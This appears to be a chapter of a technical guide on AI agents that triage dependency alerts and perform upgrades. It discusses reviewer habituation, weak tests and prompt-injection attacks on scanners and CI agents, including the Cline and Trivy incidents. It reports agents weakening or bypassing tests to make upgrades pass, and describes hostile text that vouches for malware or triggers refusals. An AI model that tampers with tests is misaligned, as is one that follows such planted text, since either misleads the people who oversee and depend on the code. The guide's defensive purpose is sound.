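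A score of 100% can rest on just five projects. If an update broke one project in five, all five would still pass about a third of the time. Some projects' checks don't test the dependency, and a check that only adds a label to the pull request can count as a success. Rombaut and colleagues recommend showing a confidence interval beside the score and giving more weight to projects with good tests.

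In the same study, a project's history of merging Dependabot updates predicted its next decision better than the score did. This could reflect well-earned trust or habit. Developers merged 28% of the updates whose checks had failed, perhaps because they knew some failures were unrelated to the update.

### Whether reviewers relax with experience

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from coding agents, but the rate varied widely by agent, from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI Codex. The median time to a decision on Codex's pull requests was under an hour. A quick merge can mean that the change was simple or that nobody looked closely, and merge rates alone can't distinguish the two.

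In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median time until the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. The size of the pull requests barely changed, and approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. Delays also grew longer, probably because the queue was growing rather than because reviewers were reading more carefully.

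The agents may also have improved during those months, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their work. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could settle this. They attribute the trend to reviewers' experience rather than the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because each reviewer gained experience as time passed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds a similar trend but uses the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support.

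In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite trend. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to near the rate for human pull requests, about 14%.

Both findings could be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured how regular reviewers behaved. A team could review every pull request but do so less carefully.

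The reviewer is often the person who started the agent. That person was the only one to review 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no reviewer besides their author. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't.

None of these studies isolates dependency upgrades, but Twist and Zhang looked at agents' pull requests that add a new dependency. In Go projects, these were merged less than half as often as other pull requests. In other languages, their merge rate was at most 10% lower, so most reviewers don't seem to be much more cautious about new dependencies.

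Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person, but they did not test either measure. A team could test its own reviewers by occasionally submitting an upgrade with a known, harmless fault and recording who notices it.

### Why a passing build is weak evidence

A test can detect a fault in a dependency only if it runs the faulty code and checks the result. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) found that in 521 Java projects with good tests, the tests covered only 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 20% of the calls to transitive ones.

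They then created 1,122,420 artificial updates, each with a simple fault in code that a project used. According to Rombaut and colleagues' summary, the tests detected an average of 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. These figures are five years old and cover one language. Agents may have added tests to many projects since then, but more tests help only if they check results that depend on the package.

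A rough calculation shows what this means for a reviewer. In *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023), researchers updated outdated dependencies in Java projects and found that 11.58% of the updates contained changes that broke something for the project. If tests catch 47% of such problems, then out of 1,000 updates:

$$116 \text{ faulty} \times 0.47 \approx 54 \text{ caught} \qquad \frac{116-54}{1000-54} \approx 6.6\% \text{ of passing updates are faulty}$$

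A passing build would therefore roughly halve the risk. The real benefit may be larger, because many breaking changes stop a Java program from compiling, which is easier to notice than the artificial faults were.

Large companies with extensive checks also miss faulty updates. Spotify automatically merges most changes across its services once they pass its safety checks. Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that in 2026 an automated dependency upgrade passed those checks but failed in production and affected users. Spotify is responding by strengthening its safeguards and its ability to undo changes. It also schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the service, so that someone is there to notice a problem.

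A team can run a small version of Hejderup and Gousios's experiment on its own code. The web shop's developers could temporarily replace Paperleaf with a copy that returns blank pages. If every test still passes, a passing build is no evidence that a Paperleaf upgrade works. Repeating this for the 20 most important packages would show which upgrades the tests can check.

### When the agent changes the tests

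If an upgrade breaks the tests, an agent can make them pass by repairing the code or by weakening the tests. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 203 real upgrades that had needed changes to the project's code. An agent received the project as it was before the upgrade and an instruction to upgrade one package. The researchers then ran tests the agent had not seen, taken from the developers' own upgrade.

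GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI did best of the ten combinations of model and software, completing 100 of the 203 upgrades. All ten failed on 65. The 203 upgrades were harder than typical updates, most of which need no repair, and newer models may do better. Testing didn't ensure success. GPT-5.5 ran a build or tests in 169 of its 203 attempts, and those attempts included at least 69 of its 103 failures.

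Models labelled the causes of all 1,262 failed attempts. The most common cause was an incomplete change, found in 36.5% of them. In one project, a library had started using a larger number type for its identifiers. Two agents updated the code that called the library but did not change a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type.

The labels also recorded test tampering, defined as clearly weakening or bypassing a test, in 71 failed attempts (5.6%). Claude Opus 4.8 in Copilot CLI had the highest rate, at 11 of 115. The exact figures are uncertain because the two labelling models agreed only moderately before a third settled their disagreements. The figures also exclude any successful attempts in which the agent both repaired the code and weakened a test.

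Forbidding agents to edit tests would block many correct upgrades. In 142 of the 203 cases, the original developers changed existing tests or their supporting data to match the new version. In one case, involving the database ArcadeDB, adding one to the largest possible integer caused an error in the new version of its query engine instead of returning a number. Two agents wrote extra code to preserve the old result, which the existing test expected. The correct upgrade was to accept the new behaviour and change the test.

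A reviewer therefore has to find out why a test changed. Three checks make this easier, and a program can run all of them:

1. **Run the old tests on the finished upgrade.** For every test that now fails, the agent has to cite the release note or migration guide that explains the new behaviour.
2. **Run the new tests on the upgraded package without the agent's repair.** At least one should fail. If they all pass, they don't check whether the repair was necessary. Luo and colleagues used the same condition to select their 203 tasks.
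3. **Compare the number of tests that ran before and after.** A drop may mean that the agent deleted or skipped some.

Suppose a test requires that the shop's PDF contain the customer's name. In Paperleaf 4, the function first returns a placeholder and delivers the PDF later. An agent could loosen the test to accept any return value, including the placeholder. The second check would expose this because the loosened test would pass even with the shop's unrepaired code.

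### Should people still review upgrades?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes, explicitly including dependency updates. Monperrus, one of the researchers behind YUL, bases the argument on existing studies rather than a new experiment. It has three main steps:

- Human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and often miss deeper errors.
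- Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so human approval becomes a formality that delays work without making it safer.
- An agent can read the whole project and run its tests at any hour, which makes its review cheaper and more thorough.

The pressure described in the second step is real. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify had to review its quality controls as the number of merged changes grew. The argument is even stronger for a routine dependency update, because a reviewer who sees only two version numbers has little to inspect.

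The evidence for the third step is weaker. Monperrus relies heavily on agents' success at fixing reported bugs, but a reviewer has to find faults that nobody has reported. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined how developers responded to 53,086 review comments by agents and classed 71% as useful, mainly because someone had marked them as resolved. In a sample of discussions about unresolved comments, the most common reasons for not resolving them were that the agent was wrong or that the developers had intentionally designed the code that way. These figures don't show how many faults the agents missed, which matters more when their approval is enough to merge a change.

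Research on code quality gives some support for relying on agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. But projects had already rejected 2,135 of the 9,428 agent pull requests in the wider sample, so the result is limited evidence of how often agents' changes would introduce bugs without that screening.

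Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing model may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code, and that hostile text in a change could manipulate an agent's review. To address missed faults, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. But different models often make or approve the same mistakes, as they did in the tests by Sonatype and by Barsch and colleagues.

A second check is more independent if it uses different evidence. For example, a model's misreading of the release notes can't affect a program that lists every new package in the lockfile. For routine updates, replacing a hurried human approval with several such programs would probably make merging safer. The case for replacing human approval is much weaker when an agent has repaired code as part of the update, because many such repairs fail.

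Monperrus also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, so the practical disagreement is about which upgrades belong in that group.

### Merge rules by risk

The size of a version change alone is a poor measure of risk. The rule that merged the malicious axios release into generator-jhipster accepted everything except major versions. The rules below are also based on the contents of the change. They follow from the evidence above, but nobody has tested them as a set. If an upgrade fits more than one row, the lowest one applies.

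| Route | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Merge automatically | Only the manifest and lockfile change, the release is past its cooldown, the tests pass, and the team knows that those tests notice when the package misbehaves |
| Require a second independent check | The agent changed the project's code, the lockfile contains a new package, the tests barely use the upgraded package, or an urgent fix skipped its cooldown |
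| Require a person | A test changed or disappeared, an install script or wider permission appeared, the package handles logins or payments, the upgrade is a new major version, or any check failed or gave no result |

The second check could compare the output of the old and new versions. For Paperleaf, a program could generate the same 100 invoices with both and flag any difference in the text. If the check uses a model, the model should receive the code and the migration guide but not the first agent's explanation of why the change is safe.

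A team that merges upgrades automatically also needs a quick way to undo them. It should keep the previous build ready and deploy each upgrade separately, during working hours. If ten upgrades go out together and the shop breaks, someone has to work out which one caused it.

Paperleaf 4.2.1 is a patch update that corrects the spacing in one font, and it has been public for ten days. The upgrade changes only Paperleaf's entry in the lockfile. Two tests failed when the team made Paperleaf produce blank pages, so the tests do check its output. The upgrade merges automatically on Tuesday morning. If 4.2.1 had added a small font package, it would have needed a second check, and if that package had an install script, a person would have had to look at it.

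Gridmoss 6.1.0, a major update to the shop's spreadsheet package, needs a newer version of Node.js, the software that runs the shop's server code. An agent updates both, rewrites part of the supplier import page and changes two tests. A person has to approve this, preferably someone other than the developer who started the agent. The reviewer begins with the two tests and the passages in the migration guide that supposedly justify the changes. The upgrade isn't urgent, so it can wait until the reviewer has time to read it carefully.

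Attackers are exploiting the flaw in Paperleaf, and version 4.1.2, which fixes it, came out this morning. If the shop already ran 4.1.1, only the version number would change. Verifying the advisory and the release would serve as the second check, so the fix could merge immediately and a person could review it afterwards.

But the shop still runs 3.4.0, so the upgrade moves it to a new major version and the agent has to rewrite eleven calls. The team first switches off PDF invoices, which stops the attack and is easy to reverse. The agent then prepares the upgrade, and the developer on call reviews it before doing any other work.

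The ordinary tests don't show whether the flaw is gone, so the developer adds one that enters a company name crafted to point to a harmless dummy file. The file's contents should appear in the invoice with version 3.4.0 but not with 4.1.2. If no developer is available that night, invoicing stays off until morning.

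## Limiting the damage from hostile text and compromised tools

An agent that handles alerts and updates reads a lot of text written by strangers. Anyone can open an issue or a pull request on a public project, and a package's publisher writes its source code, comments and release notes. An attacker can put instructions for the model in any of these, a technique called prompt injection. Unlike malicious releases such as the axios one, which do their damage when a machine runs them, this text can work as soon as a model reads it.

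### Why models confuse data with instructions

A typical AI package scanner sends a language model a request to look for malware, followed by the contents of the suspect file. The model receives both as one block of text and cannot reliably tell where the request ends and the file begins. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, compares this to SQL injection, in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form.

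Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models don't separate instructions from other text as strictly. Developers can label which text comes from the user and which from a file, and train the model to treat them differently, but training only makes the model less likely to confuse them. A model can also be too suspicious, as when DeepSeek suspected that YUL's genuine corrections were an attack.

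In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline in real GitHub workflows. They describe leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in a pull request's description, but at least one serious attack worked against every provider's agent.

The worst attacks exploited the files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, in which many projects keep standing instructions for their agents. When a workflow downloads a stranger's pull request for review, it may also download the stranger's version of such a file, which the agent then loads as the team's own instructions. A model that is better at spotting suspicious text helps little here, because the software around it presents the text as trusted. A workflow can avoid the problem by loading these files only from the default branch.

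The study covers only workflows that start without a person's approval. For Google's agent, the researchers also changed a setting so that pull requests from outsiders could reach the repository's secrets, which made that setup riskier than the standard one.

### Text that vouches for a package

Hostile text in a package can lead a model to judge malicious code safe. In late 2025, the security company Koi reported an npm package, `eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2`, that posed as a version of a popular code-checking tool. Version 1.2.1 contained a statement that the package was safe. The program never used this statement, so its only plausible purpose was to influence a model scanning the file. During installation, the package sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.

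Koi doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any scanner. It might have, since an unexplained "SAFE" label swayed some models in Shahriar and colleagues' tests.

An advisory lookup wouldn't have helped, because no vulnerability database listed version 1.2.1. The Open Source Security Foundation's automated analysis had flagged version 1.1.6 in February 2024, but npm left the package online and the attacker kept publishing new versions. Downloads had reached nearly 17,000 by the time Koi published its report.

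### Scans that never finish

An attacker can also try to stop the scanner from returning a verdict. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, examined a June 2026 sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The malicious file began with text on a subject that models are trained to refuse. If the scanner's model refused to analyze the file, it would not report the malware further down.

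Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude refused in every setup. Gemini refused through its API but recognised the malware in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to identify the malware correctly before a separate safety filter cut it off, so a more capable model might not help. Providers adjust these filters, so the results may have changed since.

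Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of another malware sample that used the same trick. According to that analysis, ordinary pattern matching and behavioural rules still work because they have no refusal mechanism to trigger.

A file's size can keep a scanner from analysing it, just as a model's refusal can. In June 2026, attackers hid malicious code in `ai-sdk-ollama`, an npm package with over 100,000 weekly downloads, as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. The file was 4.5 MB, too long for many models to read at once. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of scanner with three models on 512 large files. The scanners analysed only 69.1% to 85.7% of the files, depending on the combination of scanner and model.

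Researchers at the scanning company Socket built a program that decodes hidden code and removes irrelevant parts before the model reads the file. It raised coverage to between 98.8% and 100% and cut the share of missed malware by up to 18.6 percentage points. But such filtering can remove the wrong code, as it did in some of the scanners Evron reviewed.

If a scan doesn't finish, the package should stay on hold until another scanner or a person has examined it. Evron found scanners that accidentally treated an unreadable reply from the model as "no vulnerability", a flaw that attackers can exploit deliberately. A team can test for it without a hostile file by replacing the model's reply with a refusal, a blank and a sentence cut off halfway, and checking that the package stays on hold each time.

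### Agents that misuse their credentials

Hostile text does the most harm when the agent can act on it. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes research at Aikido Security on workflows that put text from issues, pull requests or commits directly into an agent's prompt. One of these workflows, in the repository for Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, used an agent to sort new issues.

That agent could run only four commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on issues. But it had access to several secrets, including a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Aikido used a private copy and test credentials to show that a hostile issue could make the agent publish its secrets in that issue. Limiting the agent to four commands gave little protection because some of those commands could write to a public page. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

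Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched 13,392 agent workflows for similar flaws. They confirmed 496 as exploitable, about one for every 27 workflows, and 343 of those were previously unknown. The count includes only what their tool detected. In some workflows, the agent itself did nothing harmful, but a later script acted on its answer, which the attacker had influenced.

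Many of these flaws depend on who can start the agent. By default, the GitHub actions for Claude Code and Codex respond only to people with write access to the repository, but each has a setting that lets anyone start it. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 supposedly AI-based actions and found that only 21 had any control over who could start them, although 301 of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model.

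Read-only access can be dangerous too. In *GitLost*, Levi reports that a crafted issue in a public repository could make an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows reveal data from the same organisation's private repositories. Isbarov and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that can read untrusted text, access private data and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft.

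### How Cline lost control of a release

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have reported five million installations. In December 2025, they added a workflow that used Claude to answer new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. Aikido had publicly described this kind of misconfiguration weeks earlier.

The timeline below combines Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) with the account of Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

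| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-handling agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately. Several follow-up messages also bring no substantive reply |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflow fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token |
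| 10 February | An anonymous email tells Khan that stolen Cline credentials still work. Khan forwards the warning |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses the remaining token to publish Cline 2.3.0. Cline releases a corrected version about eight hours later |

The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, its workflow wasn't isolated from the one that published nightly releases, because both could use the same cache, where GitHub stores files to speed up later builds. Someone who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, and the release workflow would load them while it held the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

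The only changes in version 2.3.0 were the version number and a new install script that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, without asking. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and Cline describes the change as benign, but whoever held the token could have published malware instead. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000.

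The LWN item also states as fact that the attacker got the token through the issue-handling agent. Khan calls this the most obvious route but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Khan did show, on a copy of the repository, that the agent could be made to run an outsider's code, and the signs of tampering in the release workflow fit the rest of the explanation.

Cline removed the issue-handling agent, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing. Removing the caches matters as much as replacing the tokens. If an attacker's code could still have entered the release workflow, it could have used the new short-lived credential to publish a package with valid provenance.

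The mistake with the npm token was easy to make because npm's page for the organisation listed no active tokens, even though the exposed one still worked. Cline now checks that the credential itself no longer works instead of relying on a dashboard.

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a similar chain, from an issue-labelling agent through a shared cache towards the next release of OpenAI's Codex.

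### When the scanner is the compromised dependency

A scanner is third-party code that often runs on a machine holding secrets, though teams tend to think of it as part of their defences. Many projects run Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, through a GitHub action called `trivy-action`, which uses another action, `setup-trivy`, to install the scanner.

StepSecurity (2026) reports that an autonomous bot exploited a badly configured workflow on 28 February 2026 and stole one of Trivy's access tokens. Aqua began replacing its credentials but didn't revoke them all at once. According to the GitHub advisory reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the attacker may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

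On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action` and all seven of `setup-trivy` to malicious code. Projects that referred to the actions by tag ran the new code without any change to their own files. The malicious `trivy-action` stayed available for about 12 hours, and the malicious Trivy release and `setup-trivy` for three to four hours. On 22 March, the attacker used separate credentials to publish two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub.

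According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), users were unlikely to notice because the malicious action first collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets, then ran the normal scan and produced the expected report. An agent that read the report would have had no reason to doubt it. GitHub did not publish its advisory until 24 March (GCVE, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23*, 2026).

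### Which harms the safeguards limit

Most of the standard safeguards protect credentials. They are designed on the assumption that attacks through hostile text or a compromised tool will sometimes succeed, and they limit what those attacks can do.

| Safeguard | False "clean" verdict | Unfinished scan | Misused or stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reading from writing | No effect | No effect | Limits |
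| Short-lived, minimal credentials | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| Restricted network access | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| No install scripts | Limits the consequences | Limits the consequences | Limits |
| Actions pinned to commit hashes | No effect | No effect | Limits |
| Structured output only | Small effect | Exposes it | Limits |

None of these stops a false claim about a package from skewing a model's verdict, so a "clean" verdict should never be enough to release a package from its cooldown. Checks that don't use a model are a better defence. Cohen points out that the Shai-Hulud sample had an install script although the package supposedly contained only type definitions, a mismatch that a simple rule can detect. Text that tries to manipulate a scanner is also a warning sign, but not proof, because a security tool might include such text in its own tests.

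### Separating the jobs

The web shop could handle its Paperleaf upgrade in four jobs, each on a fresh machine.

| Job | What it works with | What it can change | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the upgrade (agent) | Release notes, package source, the shop's code | Only files on its own machine | None on the machine |
| Propose it (ordinary program) | The agent's answer | A new branch and a draft pull request | A token for this repository that expires when the job ends |
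| Build and test | The proposed code and new packages | Nothing outside its machine | None |
| Release | Merged code | The live shop | The deployment credential |

The agent still needs a key to use its model. A small relay program on another machine can hold the key and add it to each request, so that neither the agent nor a malicious package can read it. The relay can also enforce a spending limit.

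Splitting work into separate jobs adds protection only if the untrusted job can't write to anything the others use. Wang and colleagues report that the issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository already used one job to choose labels and another to apply them. Worty and Madder's attack chain bypassed that separation through the shared cache. The shop's release job should therefore install everything afresh and ignore caches, even though this makes releases slower.

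**Structured output** limits what the agent can pass to the program that opens the pull request. For a dependency alert, the answer might contain the alert number, a version from the list of approved candidates, and a verdict of "affected", "not affected" or "unclear". The program rejects anything else and treats a refusal or a missing field as "unclear". It never runs any part of the answer as a command.

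An attacker can still push the agent towards a permitted but wrong answer, such as "not affected". The program can require evidence for that verdict, such as the value of a setting, and check it directly. A code change is harder to constrain because it can't be reduced to a few fixed choices. The program can at least reject changes to workflow files, agent instructions and package manager settings, and leave the tests and the reviewer to check other changes.

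### Credentials and network access

A credential should cover only the repository and actions that the job needs. In the *GitLost* case, a token limited to the public repository would have left the agent with no private data to reveal. In one of Isbarov and colleagues' attacks, the agent found a token that GitHub's standard checkout step had stored on the machine. That step can be set not to store the token.

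Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential is useful, but a program that steals a token can use it within seconds. After a suspected theft, the team should revoke all affected credentials together, then try the old ones to confirm that they fail. Trivy's maintainers did not revoke all of theirs together, and Cline did not check that its old credentials had stopped working.

Network rules make it harder to send stolen data out, for example by letting the agent's machine reach only the relay and a package registry. This would have blocked the Trivy malware's main route, a server whose name resembled Aqua's. But as a fallback, the malware could create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the data there. The package that Koi found sent data through a legitimate automation service, and the Gemini CLI agent could have leaked its secrets through an ordinary issue.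 A rule that allows all of GitHub leaves the repository and issue routes open, so network limits work best on machines that hold no secrets.

### Install scripts and pinned actions

The axios malware, the altered Cline release and the package that Koi found all relied on install scripts. GitHub (2026) announced that version 12 of npm would stop running dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. Version 12 came out on 8 July (Gooding, 2026). Teams on older versions have to turn the scripts off themselves.

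Some legitimate packages need a script, for instance to compile part of their code. An agent whose build fails because the script is blocked may add the package to the list of exceptions, so a person should approve every addition.

Turning off scripts doesn't stop a package's code from running later, when the program or a test loads it. GitHub (2026) warned in February that a dependency downloaded directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts disabled. The npm option `--allow-git=none` blocks such dependencies. The Hacker News (2026) described 19 compromised Python packages whose malware tried to run whenever Python started. The build machine therefore still needs to be free of credentials.

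Pinning `trivy-action` to a commit hash protected most projects that did so, but not all. Versions from before 9 April 2025 referred to `setup-trivy` by a movable tag, so a project pinned to one of those versions could run a safe `trivy-action` that installed a malicious `setup-trivy`. Teams also need to check that a pinned action pins the actions it uses.

GitHub's "Immutable" label does not give the same protection as a hash. Aqua found the label next to the tags that the attacker had moved, possibly because the attacker had locked the malicious versions in place.

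Pinning also works only if the tool enforces it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw disclosed in September 2026 in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four could pin a plugin to a reviewed commit, but none verified that the files they ended up with matched that commit.

### Testing the pipeline under attack

Suppose an attacker takes over Paperleaf and uses its release notes to make the shop's agent follow any instruction. The agent can then waste the relay's budget, choose the wrong candidate version or write a harmful code change. It holds no token for the attacker to steal and can't publish anything. The harmful change can still reach a draft pull request. The merge rules apply there, but a hidden fault could get through if the tests are weak and the reviewer is in a hurry.

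A team can also require a person to approve each run before the agent reads an outsider's text. Isbarov and colleagues note that refusing approval blocks every attack they studied. Once a run is approved, though, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the check. Approval therefore works best for rare requests from unknown contributors, because people are less likely to approve those out of habit.

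Simulated tests can make an agent look safer than it is. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with those from three test suites that imitate an agent's tools. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the best suite missed 10 and the other two missed all 14, mainly because the suites didn't reproduce the files and credentials on a real build machine. A more reliable test runs the team's actual workflow in a temporary repository, with fake credentials that trigger an alarm if anyone uses them. The team should repeat this test whenever it gives the agent a new tool or permission.

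## Auditing dismissals and undoing mistakes

When an agent takes over triage, the number of open alerts usually falls, whether or not the agent triages well. In the earlier example of 1,000 scanner findings, the agent dismissed 865, including 22 real vulnerabilities, and left 135 open. A chart of open alerts would have looked the same if all 865 had been false alarms.

The team can find the 22 hidden vulnerabilities by rechecking dismissals or by testing the agent on cases with known answers. If it does neither, it may first learn of them when an attacker exploits them.

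### What to record for each dismissal

Anyone who dismisses a Dependabot alert has to choose a reason, and adding a comment is optional. According to GitHub, the organisation's audit log shows who dismissed the alert, when and why. But one reason can cover a whole page of alerts, and GitHub's instructions don't mention an expiry date for dismissals.

GitHub also suggests dismissing an alert when the team has scheduled extensive work to upgrade the package. The dismissed alerts can therefore include real vulnerabilities that are waiting for a fix. Unless the team marks these alerts separately, an auditor can't tell them from the agent's mistakes.

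The table shows a fuller record for the Zipwren alert, which the web shop's agent proposed to dismiss because the supplier import page was turned off.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Zipwren 2.6.1, from the lockfile of the deployed build |
| Verdict | Not affected |
| Reason | The supplier import page is off |
| Evidence | The live server's setting, with the time of the reading, and the commit the agent examined |
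| Versions | Scanner and its rules, model, prompt, and advisory text |
| Owner | The developer responsible for supplier imports |
| Expiry | 90 days, or as soon as the setting changes |

The reason for a dismissal has to be a fact that someone can check again, so "low risk" doesn't qualify. If a model or scanner turns out to be faulty, the team can use the recorded version numbers to find every dismissal that relied on it. The owner of a dismissal should be someone likely to know when that fact changes.

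How long a dismissal should last is a matter of judgement. A dismissal that depends on a setting might expire after 90 days, and one that depends on the server's operating system after a year. If a program can read the setting, it can renew the dismissal without involving anyone. People asked to renew hundreds of dismissals at once would probably approve them hurriedly.

### When to reopen a dismissal

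Some events should trigger a new check before the expiry date.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The recorded reason stops being true | Reopen the alert immediately |
| The project's code or lockfile changes in a way that affects the package | Repeat the checks that the dismissal relied on |
| The advisory lists new versions or another vulnerable function | Assess the alert again from the start |
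| Attackers begin exploiting the flaw | Have a person recheck the dismissal that day |
| The team changes the model, prompt or scanner | Rerun a sample of old dismissals and reopen any that the new setup disputes |
| Someone finds a wrong dismissal | Recheck others with the same reason or the same tool version |

A better model is a reason to look back at old dismissals, because the old model's verdicts stay in force until someone replaces them.

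Reopening every dismissal after every commit would bring back the original workload. The program should therefore compare each change with the recorded reason for the dismissal. A change to the import settings is relevant to the Zipwren dismissal, but a new colour on the checkout page is not.

### How many dismissals to recheck

If a share *p* of dismissals is wrong, a randomly chosen one is right with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* of them are all right is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. With the earlier example's error rate of 2.6%, a sample of 100 gives:

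$$P(\text{no mistakes in the sample}) = (1-p)^n = 0.974^{100} \approx 0.07$$

The team would therefore find nothing wrong about 7% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, the probability of finding none has to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.974} \approx 113.7$$

That means 114 dismissals, or 19 hours of work at ten minutes each. In the earlier example the agent saved about 144 hours of reading, so most of the benefit remains.

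In practice the team doesn't know *p*. After a sample without mistakes, it can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean result became implausible. Setting the same probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Dismissals checked without finding a mistake | Upper bound on the share that is wrong | Time needed |
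|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 3 hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 598 | 0.5% | 100 hours |

If a sample of 100 dismissals contains no errors, the upper bound on the share of dismissals that are wrong is 3%. The agent could still have missed a much larger share of the real vulnerabilities. Three per cent of 865 dismissals is about 26 vulnerabilities, and if the agent kept 78 other real ones, it would have missed a quarter of the total.

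The formulas hold only if the sample is random and the reviewer recognises every mistake. A reviewer who recognises only 80% of mistakes would find none in a sample of 100 about 12% of the time, instead of 7%. Reviewers should catch more mistakes if they reach their own verdict before reading the agent's explanation. In Barsch and colleagues' tests, the reviewing models saw only the agent's account and missed that the agent had used the wrong version.

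The formulas also treat each dismissal as a separate decision. If the agent closed 40 alerts for the same reason, those dismissals will often be right or wrong together, so checking five of them provides little more information than checking one.

### Sampling by weakness type and severity

Mistakes tend to cluster. In Xiong and Zhang's benchmark test, four types of weakness, including weak hashing, accounted for over 90% of the wrong dismissals. If the 865 dismissals followed the same pattern, and the agent cleared false alarms equally well in both groups, they would divide roughly like this:

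| Group | Dismissals | Wrong | In a pooled sample of 100 | In a sample split by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four weak types | 210 | 20 | About 24 | 50 |
| All other types | 655 | 2 | About 76 | 50 |

With a pooled sample, reviewers spend three-quarters of their time on the group with hardly any mistakes. Splitting the sample equally between the groups takes as long, but reduces the chance of finding no mistakes from 7% to less than 1%. It also shows the team where the agent is failing.

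To estimate the overall error rate from a split sample, the team has to weight each group by its size. Suppose reviewers find five mistakes among the 50 dismissals from the weak types and none among the other 50. The overall estimate is then 10% of 210 dismissals plus 0% of 655, or about 21 mistakes in 865, which is 2.4% rather than the unweighted 5%. Finding no mistakes in the second group is still weak evidence that its error rate is low, since the upper bound is 5.8%.

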